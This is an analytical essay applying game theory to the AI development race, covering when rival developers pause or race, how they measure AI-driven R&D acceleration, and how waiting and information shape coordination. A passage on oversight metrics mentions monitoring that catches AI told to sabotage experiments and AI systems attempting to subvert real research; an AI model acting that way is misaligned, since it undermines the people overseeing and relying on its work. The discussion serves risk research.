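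Two features of the model limit what it implies for AI. First, an attack on a currency can succeed without everyone, so a large trader can make up for absent small ones. In the running example, most of the danger remains if a single small developer carries on, and no large developer can make up for that. Second, the large trader wants the attack to succeed. Corsetti and colleagues note that a large investor with money in the threatened currency would have the opposite effect, because it would prefer no attack and would join one only if it thought an attack was likely enough. A dominant AI company that earns more from the race than its rivals do might likewise make those rivals less willing to slow.

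### Four worlds for a frontrunner and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the leader and the laggard directly. The players are two states that want artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries no risk. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for both states. Racing makes a state more likely to win, and a parameter σ determines how much a given advantage affects who wins.

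Suppose the winner takes all (W = 1), σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner leads by 0.2 on the model's scale of capability. If both states do the same thing, the frontrunner wins 88 percent of the time. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent. It prefers to pause alongside the frontrunner only if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−B))P − 1,

where s = 0.85 is the chance that a racing winner stays safe, B = (1 − s)/σ = 1.5 is the boost from racing, and P = 0.88 is the frontrunner's chance of winning. The result is about 3.6. In other words, the laggard joins a pause only if a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Three similar formulas give the other thresholds:

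| Cost of catastrophe above which a state pauses | No lead | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | Any |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Frontrunner, if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

These thresholds produce four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both states race. In Trust, there are two stable outcomes, as in a stag hunt: both states pause or both race. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. Equal states go from Preemption to Trust at a cost of 1.6 and from Trust to Safe Harmony at 8.9. With a lead of 0.2, there is no Trust world, and the states go from Preemption to Subversion at 1.4 and then to Safe Harmony at 3.6.

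A lead therefore removes the coordination problem and makes the outcome depend on the laggard. Whether that is an improvement depends on what equal states would do in the Trust world. Roussel and colleagues leave this to diplomacy and signals of intent, since both states in their model know C exactly. If each state instead had a slightly noisy private reading of C, equal states would pause under the even-odds test once the cost reached about 2.9. With a lead of 0.2, the laggard doesn't pause until the cost reaches 3.6, so by that test the lead delays a joint pause.

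The laggard joins at a lower value when the prize is smaller or the advantage is less decisive. If W falls to 0.7, it joins at 2.2 instead of 3.6. If σ doubles to 0.2, it joins at 1.6. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always wins the race, so σ measures how much the outcome depends on luck.

The same feature makes their pause milder than a moratorium and closer to careful development. Even if both states pause, one of them, usually the frontrunner, goes on to win safely, so the state in front gives up little by pausing.

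The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The 15 percent risk is a judgement informed by surveys of researchers. To argue that states increasingly fear a catastrophe, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but they don't give a value for C, and without one nobody can tell whether the United States and China are in Preemption or already in Subversion. The extensions that Roussel and colleagues leave to future work include unequal beliefs about C and uncertainty about who is ahead. They expect additional players to shrink the range in which a pause is rational, in line with the n-developer formula.

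### When a laggard cuts corners

The laggard that races against a pausing leader also appears in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy a technology before they have learned to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable laggard that is highly hostile to the leader is more dangerous, because it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. If it catches up, the shared risk falls because it no longer needs to gamble.

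Hostility here has much the same effect as g and L in the running example, since it makes a rival's victory more painful and one's own more valuable. Slowing a laggard down could make the race safer if it leaves the laggard too far behind to win, but more dangerous if the laggard is still close enough to win by being reckless, so the width of the gap is not good or bad in itself.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, work to make those technologies safer may achieve less than expected or even backfire, because people take more risks when each risk becomes smaller. This is called risk compensation, and it can also happen around a cut-off. At r = 3, two identical developers in the running example slow and get 0. If safety research reduces the danger by a fifth, to 2.4, it falls below the cut-off of 2.8, so both developers proceed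 and end up worse off, with −2 each. Reducing the danger to below 0.8 would make proceeding worthwhile for both.

### Can a leader better afford to slow?

In the running example with unequal developers, the leader needs to be 30 percent confident that the laggard will slow, while the laggard needs to be 70 percent confident that the leader will. If the leader expects the laggard to proceed, it slows only when r is above 6, twice the threshold at which both would slow. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 pauses even when the laggard races, once a catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad as winning is good.

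The difference comes from what happens when a leader slows alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a frontrunner that pauses still wins 62 percent of the time, and its win prevents a catastrophe because only the winner's AI can cause one. Pausing therefore cuts the total risk from 15 percent to less than 6. In the running example, the laggard's work is dangerous whether or not the leader is ahead, so the leader removes only a fifth of the danger by slowing. A leader can therefore safely slow alone if it would still arrive first and its safe system would prevent the laggard from causing a disaster later. Roussel and colleagues concede that a state that lost might continue and build its own AI.

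The leader's L could instead be larger than the laggard's, since investors may value a company because it is in front. Suppose the two developers exchange their values of L, so that the leader loses 2 by slowing alone and the laggard loses 0.5. The leader then needs 56 percent confidence and the laggard 44. The threshold stays at 2.97 because it depends on the product of the two losses, which the exchange doesn't change.

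## What evidence of self-acceleration do developers see, and do they have reason to look?

The thresholds worked out so far assume that each developer has a reading of the danger r, but no company can measure r directly. Companies have usage counts, benchmark scores and staff opinions about how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each company has to infer from this acceleration signal how dangerous it would be to carry on.

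### What developers measured in 2026

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's research and development (R&D) its own AI models do. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude models "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the figure.

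OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI has also published figures on how fast it runs experiments and how often its AI needs a person to step in, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

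The share of work that AI does is different from how much it speeds up projects. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, projects would finish only 1.35 times as fast.

The best public estimate of how much a developer has sped up comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside the company. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised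 if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Their main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score:

| Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
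| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though this number is very uncertain.

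Anthropic's own staff gave far higher figures. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

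In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR, which could read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It said the public report understated the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). However, a method with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.

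### From speed to danger

A doubling of speed could be a one-off gain or the start of a runaway process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep getting faster even if a company added no researchers or computing power. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is above 1:

return to research × growth in research effort per unit of capability × growth in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency.

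They set the first quantity to 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled. They put the third at about 6.5 when capability is measured in ECI points. The second must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher must make research at least 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing two Claude models 16 points apart. The older one, released in February 2025, had no clearly positive effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers using the much newer one reported working four times as fast, a compounded gain of 9 percent per point. The researchers conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

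Small changes to the inputs can reverse this conclusion. One of the estimates they list has efficiency growing tenfold a year, counting all algorithmic improvements, not only those in the first stage of training. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the estimated gain of 9 percent. The reported speed-up matters just as much. If engineers were 12 times as productive after 16 points of progress, the gain would be 17 percent per point, but if that took 24 points, it would be 11 percent. METR considers self-reports the weakest evidence, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

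*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) explains why the speed of progress is not enough to show whether AI is accelerating itself. Its model compares how much a gain in capability helps the next round of research with how much harder each further advance becomes. Gains amplify themselves when the ratio of the two is above 1. Extra money or computing power can make progress very fast without changing the ratio, and the ratio can pass 1 long before anyone notices. Suppose the ratio is 1.1, a gain takes half a year to feed back into research, and without feedback a gain would fade at a rate of 100 percent a year. Burtsev's equation then implies that a small gain would take almost eleven years to double. With a ratio of 2, it would take 16 months.

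He also shows that a company can misjudge the process by looking only at itself. Suppose gains at each of two labs reproduce at a ratio of 0.7 within that lab and 0.4 in the other, through published ideas or departing staff. Each lab would correctly find that its own internal ratio was below 1, but the ratio for the two together would be 1.1.

Even a perfect measure of acceleration would not show how much harm to expect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for acceleration.

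A developer that wants to estimate r also needs to know whether people can still supervise the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics. Several concern supervision, including how often a company's monitoring catches an AI that has been told to sabotage experiments, how many defects get past human reviewers, and how often AI systems have tried to subvert real research. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, more use of AI in high-stakes decisions is more worrying if defects in its work are also increasing.

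Evidence on danger is harder to collect than evidence on speed. Chan and colleagues rate benchmark tests as highly feasible, and as not very sensitive because companies like to publish good scores. They rate the sabotage experiment as low to moderate in feasibility, since it requires a realistic copy of the company's research environment. Tracing defects takes more effort than any other oversight metric. A company that has the numbers must still decide how bad they are. *Comprehension Audits* notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values of its published metrics at which it would limit automation. Two companies with identical data could therefore have very different estimates of r.

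### How much do rivals' readings have in common?

Some of the evidence is public. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. But as Anthropic points out in *When AI builds itself*, public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies.

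Unreleased models account for part of the difference. When METR added their scores, its estimate rose to 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with a recent model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that with released models alone, one could still claim that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If well-informed outsiders were that far off, a rival without access to Anthropic's data could be too, unless it had seen a similar acceleration in its own models.

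They may well have done, because frontier developers train similar models in similar ways and test them on many of the same benchmarks. Their errors are therefore likely to be correlated. Suppose that each developer's reading of r has a typical error of 0.32, nearly all of it shared with its rival, so that only 0.1 is its own. With a flat prior, the cut-off in the running example stays at about 2.8, since each developer is still equally likely to be the more alarmed of the two. But they now tend to make the same mistakes:

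| Outcome when the true danger is 3 | Separate errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both proceed | 7% | About 20% |
| Only one proceeds | 39% | About 12% |

Shared errors reduce the risk that one developer slows down alone, which developers fear, but they nearly triple the chance that both miss the danger. A benchmark index that everybody trusts could have both effects.

METR's assessment made some of Anthropic's private evidence public. The estimate of about two is now a public signal that can shift the threshold. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that a "road map for others to go faster" would make the risks worse. In Burtsev's terms, full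 disclosure would increase each lab's effect on the other. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic also had a commercial reason to redact, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

### When is the evidence worth having?

So far we have assumed that developers get their readings at no cost. In reality, a developer has to decide whether to run the tests, and the value of the results depends on what its rival is doing.

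Suppose in the running example that the danger is equally likely to be 0.4 or 6, and that a developer can find out which through an investigation that lowers its payoff by 0.2. If its rival proceeds without investigating, the developer does best to proceed at either level, so the investigation has no value to it. If its rival investigates and slows only at 6, the developer also does best to slow at 6 and proceed at 0.4. Without investigating, its best choice is to slow at both levels, which lowers its payoff by 1.9 when the danger is 0.4. Since that happens half the time, the investigation is worth 0.95.

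There are therefore two equilibria in which neither developer randomises. In one, both investigate, and each expects a payoff of 0.05 after paying to do so. In the other, neither investigates, both proceed, and each expects −3. A developer in the second equilibrium doesn't investigate because bad news would not make it slow down alone, not because it wants to avoid the news.

Christian Hellwig and Laura Veldkamp (2009), in *Knowing What Others Know*, prove a general version of this result for large groups. People who want to do what others do also want to know what others know, which can create several equilibria. People who want to do the opposite, as in a game of chicken, prefer information others lack.

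Precise readings are also worth more to a developer when its rival has them. Suppose the danger, r, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 and a developer's reading has a typical error of 0.1. If the developer had no rival, removing the error would be worth only about 0.0005, because it would choose wrongly only when r was close to 1, where slowing and proceeding are almost equally good. If it has a perfectly informed rival that follows the cut-off of 2.8, removing the error is worth about 0.01, twenty times as much, because near the cut-off it loses about 1.3 whenever it fails to match the rival. If the rival's readings also have an error of 0.1, the value falls to about 0.004, because a developer that knows the danger exactly still can't be sure what the rival will do.

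Michal Szkup and Isabel Trevino (2015) study choices of this kind in *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change*, where players pay for more precise private readings before deciding whether to attack a status quo. They find that players who want to match each other's actions do not always match each other's spending on precision. When the prior is informative, a rival with better evidence also has a different cut-off. If the cut-off moves away from the levels of danger a developer thinks likely, that developer has less reason to pay for an exact reading.

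In these examples, a developer chooses how precisely to measure the danger, but not what to ask about it. In *Coordination with Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ming Yang, 2015), players can choose any kind of information, at a cost that depends on how much they learn in total. When this cost is low, the game can again have several equilibria.

To see why, suppose that each developer can choose a level and commission a yes-or-no test of whether r is above it. If both choose 2, each can infer from a "yes" that the other will slow, so both slow, although 2 is well below the usual cut-off of 2.8. If both choose 6, both proceed when r is 5, and each is right to do so because the other is proceeding. Any level in the coordination band, from 1.5 to 8, can become the point at which they slow. Neither developer wants to test at a different level from its rival.

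This works only if a test can distinguish 1.99 from 2.01 about as easily as it distinguishes 1 from 3. Stephen Morris and Ming Yang later showed, in *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, that a single cut-off returns when nearby levels are hard enough to tell apart. The dispute over whether Anthropic's acceleration was just under or just over 2 suggests that nearby levels are currently that hard for developers to tell apart. But if every developer acted on the same published verdict from METR, they could all switch at whatever level METR chose, even if METR misjudged exactly when they reached it.

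### Evidence about rivals

One document can contain evidence both of the danger and of how far ahead a rival is. When OpenAI's leaders read that Anthropic's progress has doubled, they may conclude that self-acceleration is more dangerous than they thought, but also that Anthropic is pulling away, which would raise what OpenAI could lose by slowing. Suppose the news raises r by 0.5 for both developers in the running example, and raises g and L by 0.4 each. The cut-off then rises by 0.64, which is more than the rise in r, so the developers are further from slowing than before the news.

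Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager study the second kind of evidence in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, competitors trade safety for performance. Each competitor's capabilities may be unknown to everyone, known only to that competitor, or public. They find that more information about capabilities has two opposing effects on the risk of disaster.

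A simpler contest, with invented numbers, can show how. Each of two developers has low capability with a probability of 80 percent and high capability otherwise. The more capable one wins a prize of 1. Cutting corners on safety is enough to break a tie but not to overcome a difference in capability, and it costs the developer a certain amount in expected harm. In a tie, cutting corners raises a developer's chance of winning by half whatever its rival does. The chance that each developer cuts corners is then:

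| Expected harm from cutting corners | Capabilities unknown | Each knows only its own | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| 0.37 | 0% | 80% | 68% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 68% |

When capabilities are public, developers cut corners only in ties, which happen 68 percent of the time. This is an improvement if developers who were unsure whether the race was close would have cut corners just in case (the first two rows), but it makes things worse if that uncertainty would have kept them careful (the last two). In the third row, a developer that learns only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is low, because it then thinks a tie is likely.

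Publishing who is ahead is therefore most useful among developers that already take a small harm to themselves lightly, and most dangerous among those that uncertainty has made cautious. Frontier companies' estimates of their own expected harm are not public, so it is hard to tell which group they belong to. It is also unclear from METR's figures who is ahead, because an acceleration of 1.9 for Anthropic against 1.4 for all developers could reflect a growing lead or the way the benchmarks score different companies' models.

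### Reasons not to know

Free information can leave developers in a game worse off, because it also changes what the others do. A person deciding alone is never worse off for having it, since they can ignore it. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be 1 or 6. If neither developer can find out which, the average danger of 3.5 is above the cut-off of 2.8, so both slow and get a payoff of 0. If both can find out, they still slow at 6, but at 1 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both proceed and get −0.25 instead of the 0 they would have got without the information.

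The benefit of ignorance here averages only 0.125. If the danger is either 1 or 4 instead, the average of 2.5 is below the cut-off, so two ignorant developers both proceed and each expect a payoff of −2.125, compared with −0.125 if they could find out the danger. Ignorance therefore helps slightly when developers are already alarmed and is very harmful when they are not. It is also hard to maintain, because in the first case a developer that secretly discovered that the danger was 1 would gain 0.5 by proceeding while its rival slowed.

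A company may have more selfish reasons not to look. A finding could trigger a burdensome duty under its own safety policy. Suppose that, in the earlier example with dangers of 0.4 and 6, a finding of 6 obliged the developer to slow even if its rival carried on. It would then lose 0.5 half the time by slowing alone, so its expected loss from investigating would rise from 0.2 to 0.45, with nothing gained. In a lawsuit, a written finding could also become evidence that the company knew of a danger. Employees could leak it to the press or to a competitor that wants to know how the company became so fast.

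These reasons not to look are weaker than they seem when the evidence is about speed. A developer has to measure how well its models do research in order to decide where to use them, and its researchers would notice a large acceleration anyway. A court may also blame a company for failing to investigate a danger that it had good reason to suspect. Investors may see rapid progress as good news, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in the same month that METR published its assessment, according to ETV Bharat. But companies mostly have a commercial incentive not to look for evidence of danger, such as failed oversight or attempted sabotage. Chan and colleagues expect bad results on misaligned behaviour to reflect poorly on a company's products.

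The public record contains no clear case of a frontier developer choosing not to measure its own acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic was already monitoring itself for signs of acceleration at the time of its February 2026 risk report, and shared some of the results with METR. Anthropic later let METR's staff see unreleased models' scores and interview its researchers. A company trying to stay ignorant would be unlikely to do this, but METR's assessment covers only Anthropic and does not rule out that other developers avoid measuring their acceleration.

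There is better evidence that a company may know more than it discloses. Anthropic's public statement in August was more reassuring than its private one, and most of the key evidence in November remained hidden. This does not prove that Anthropic tried to mislead, since it published estimates of 1.5 and 1.7 with two new models before METR's 1.9 appeared. The weak staff survey is also ambiguous, because a company might design one like it either to avoid knowing the answer or because it was in a hurry.

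Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive metrics confidentially and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. These metrics could include attempts by AI systems to subvert research and the share of R&D spending that goes to computing power. Industry totals would give every developer better evidence about the common danger without showing who was ahead. They would also hide which company the bad numbers came from, so developers would have one less reason to avoid collecting them.

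## When do developers slow if they can wait and learn?

In the models so far, each developer decides once. In practice, a developer can carry on for a few months, see what its next model does and what its rivals do, and decide then. Waiting brings better evidence, but a developer that proceeds while it waits adds to the danger.

The trade-off is easiest to see for a developer with no rival. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be 0.4 or 6, and the developer will learn which after a tenth of the period that the payoffs cover. The average danger is 3.2, well above 1, the level at which a lone developer slows. The developer slows first because that gives it a higher expected payoff. If it slows while it learns, and resumes if the danger is 0.4, it expects 0.27. If it proceeds while it learns, and slows if the danger is 6, it expects 0.05.

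This result reverses if slowing is permanent, for example because the best researchers would leave and not come back. Slowing is then worth 0, and proceeding for a while is slightly better. The result also reverses if the developer can learn how dangerous the process is only by running it, because slowing is again worth 0. In both cases the developer proceeds, even though the average danger is more than three times its usual threshold. Anyone who argues for gathering more evidence before slowing needs one of these two assumptions, because otherwise a developer could gather the evidence while going slowly.

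### A second chance to join

With rivals, waiting also affects coordination. Dasgupta (2007), in *Coordination and delay in global games*, lets players put off an irreversible decision. Those who wait get accurate private information but a lower payoff if they then take the risky action. As the noise vanishes, the option to wait makes coordination failure less common than when everyone must decide at once. This result depends on the lower payoff for acting late.

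Park, Touri and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games*, analyze a similar model without assuming that the noise vanishes. For AI, the risky action would be joining a slowdown. A developer that joins in the first stage gets a payoff equal to the share of developers that ever join, minus the difficulty of the task, θ. A developer that joins in the second stage gets a fraction γ of this, and one that never joins gets 0. Each developer starts with a private, noisy reading of θ. After the first stage, those that waited see how many have joined.

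With only one stage and almost exact readings, developers would join when θ was below 0.5, by the usual even-odds reasoning. The second stage can raise this limit almost to 1. With very many developers, the others can work out θ exactly from the share that joined early, and they all join if θ is at most 1. An early joiner therefore no longer risks being left alone in a slowdown that could have worked. It loses only if θ is above 1, when no slowdown could have worked.

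If θ has a variance of 1, there is a single cut-off for joining early when the variance of the noise is below 2π. A higher γ reduces what a developer loses by waiting, so fewer join early. Park and colleagues prove that the second stage raises total payoffs if γ is low enough for the given noise, or if the noise is low enough for the given γ. Outside these ranges, the second stage can lower total payoffs, because too many developers put off joining and then collect the smaller payoff. Dasgupta's earlier working paper, *Coordination, learning, and delay*, similarly found that coordination works best when the loss from waiting is intermediate. If the loss is too small, few players go first, and the others have little to learn from.

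Part of the good news depends on Park and colleagues' assumption that late developers settle on the better outcome when more than one is possible. Whether they would do so is the original coordination problem. Suppose θ is 0.9 and a tenth of the developers have joined early. Each remaining developer gains if they all join, but one that joins alone loses. If they treated every level of further support as equally likely, they would join only when θ was below 0.55.

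Players also reach efficient outcomes in other models, for different reasons. Dasgupta, Steiner and Stewart study two players who can invest in any of many rounds and keep learning privately. They find that the players can end up investing whenever it is efficient, with little delay if their signals are precise. Larson (2016), in *Strategic Delay in Global Games*, finds that if the loss from delay is small enough, efficient investment occurs whenever it is "worth waiting for".

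These models fit a race poorly in one respect. A player who waits in them is safe, while an AI developer that waits is still proceeding. In the running example at r = 2, suppose a developer can put off slowing for the first tenth of the period. If its rival slows at once, waiting lowers the developer's payoff by 0.05. If its rival also waits, waiting raises the developer's payoff by 0.15, because it avoids falling behind. So Dasgupta's condition, that acting early gives a higher payoff, holds only if the rival acts early too, which makes the waiting period a small stag hunt of its own. Still, two developers that wait and then both slow lose only 0.15 each, compared with 1.5 if they never slow.

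*Coordination via Delay* (Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger, 2020) suggests that waiting can also reveal what a player intends. Someone who passes up the risk-dominant action at first probably means to choose the better one later. To send this signal, an AI developer would have to hold back for a while first, because a company that carries on as before while it decides looks just like one that will never slow.

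### What survival teaches

In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) study a crowd that can repeatedly attack a regime, such as a currency peg or a dictatorship. The regime falls if the share of people attacking is at least its strength, θ, which nobody knows exactly. An attacker gains if the regime falls in that period and loses otherwise. Each period, people get new private evidence about θ and see whether the regime is still there, but not how many others attacked.

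The first period is an ordinary global game with one cut-off. If the regime survives, it becomes common knowledge that it was too strong for the first attack. This removes the dominance region at the weak end, because nobody's evidence can now be encouraging enough to make them attack alone. So there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again. But as private evidence accumulates, it can outweigh what people learned from the failed attack, and a second attack may also become possible.

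For example, suppose people attack if the chance of success is at least 50 percent. They initially estimate θ at about 1, with a typical error of 1, and their first readings have the same typical error. The first attack brings down regimes with θ below about 0.22. After that, no attack is possible until the typical error of people's accumulated evidence has shrunk to about 0.14. When it reaches 0.1, an attack could bring down any regime with θ up to about 0.48, but nobody attacking is also an equilibrium.

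Long quiet periods can thus alternate with periods in which an attack might happen at any time, even though the regime's strength never changes. An observer who knew θ might be able to predict whether the regime would eventually fall, but not when attacks would occur. If people also receive public news each period, there are always several equilibria.

The closest counterpart in AI is a failed attempt at a joint slowdown. Here the regime is the race, and θ is the share of the industry that must slow to end it. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", and Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. If such an attempt failed, every developer would learn that a slowdown needs more support than it had received, and might not try again until it had much better evidence. The race could then look stable for a long time and still end suddenly.

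A regime that withstands an attack must have at least a certain strength, but a very dangerous race can still go for years without a disaster. Suppose the chance of disaster over the whole race is either 25 or 50 percent, that the two are equally likely at first, and that the risk is spread evenly over time. If half of the race passes safely, the probability that the chance is 50 percent falls only from 50 to 45 percent. For the company with $1 trillion to lose, the two chances correspond to dangers of 2 and 4, so its average estimate of the danger falls from 3 to 2.9, which is still above the cut-off of 2.8.

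With evidence this weak, a developer whose private reading is alarming enough would still slow whatever its rival did. This dominance region means the argument for a single cut-off can still start. Angeletos and colleagues consider a similar case, in which hidden shocks keep changing how large an attack the regime can withstand. The regime's survival then rules nothing out completely, and precise private evidence can restore a single outcome. Their original results remain a good approximation only when survival is still nearly conclusive.

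The absence of a catastrophe so far could be close to conclusive evidence if self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does, as at one of Conitzer's extremes. A developer that had already run such a process safely would then know that this process was harmless, but it would know little about the next, more capable one, whose danger could be quite different. A safe record is therefore good evidence about the systems developers have run but much weaker evidence about those they are deciding whether to build. Because the record is also public, by the reasoning about shared priors it may make developers proceed more than its content justifies.

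### Fear of a slowdown breaking down

Developers who have slowed together must repeatedly decide whether to stay slow. *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* (Chassang 2010) studies cooperation that lasts until a player exits, when each player has slightly inaccurate private information. The model of war and surprise attacks described earlier has the same structure.

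Suppose, with invented numbers, that each period of joint slowing is worth about 1 to each developer, and that the next period counts for 80 percent as much as this one. A slowdown that lasts is then worth 5 to each. A developer that leaves while its rival stays gets 2, one that stays while its rival leaves gets −1, and if both leave, both get 0. If a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to stay or leave, it stays only if the slowdown is worth more than 3 to it, since (3 − 1)/2 = (2 + 0)/2.

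If both developers expect the slowdown to last, it is worth 5 to them and they stay. If both expect it to collapse next period, it is worth 1 and they leave now. Either expectation can be correct, even though each developer observes the benefit with slight private noise. In a one-shot game this noise would leave one equilibrium, but here the value of cooperating today depends on what the developers expect to do tomorrow. Chassang finds that private noise therefore narrows the range of equilibria but still leaves more than one.

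If the payoff from staying alone falls from −1 to −4, a developer stays only if the slowdown is worth more than 6. Here it is worth 5, so it fails even if both developers would expect it to last. With common knowledge it could have continued, because 5 from staying is still better than 2 from leaving. An agreement that only punishes cheats may therefore be less durable than one that also protects a developer who stays when the other leaves.

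### Waiting for safety to catch up

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can also wait for safety research to advance. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while the safety threshold advances at a fixed speed s between 0 and 1. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so pausing does not reduce it. Once the more capable firm is ahead of the safety threshold, disaster can strike at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The rate of disaster stays the same or rises as that firm's lead over the threshold grows.

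Before a disaster, a firm's profits grow at a rate of α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate of β for each unit of its rival's, with α larger than β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, moving at the speed of safety, profits grow at s(α − β) and there is no risk. Racing adds (1 − s)(α − β) to the growth rate. If the rate of disaster is lower than this, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together.

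If a firm's rival will race anyway, the damage from the rival's progress is the same whatever the firm does, so racing adds (1 − s)α to the firm's own growth rate. Racing can therefore remain an equilibrium at risk levels where both firms would be better off if both paced. The two cut-offs differ by (1 − s)β, so this range of risk levels is wider when a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits more.

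Suppose α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, with time in years, and let the rate of disaster be constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. The regions are then:

| Equilibrium pattern | Disaster rate per year if s = 0.6 | Disaster rate per year if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Below 0.08 | Below 0.04 |
| Racing or pacing | 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Pacing only | Above 0.20 | Above 0.10 |

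With a disaster rate of 0.14, a safety speed of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.25, pacing is worth 7.7 years of current profits to two firms level with each other and with safety, while racing is worth only 5.3. Both pacing and racing are still equilibria. Racing stops being an equilibrium when the disaster rate is above 0.20, because a firm with a small lead would then gain by pacing for a while. As long as its rival is still catching up, the leader determines how far the frontier is from safety, and the risk-free period is worth more than the lead it gives up.

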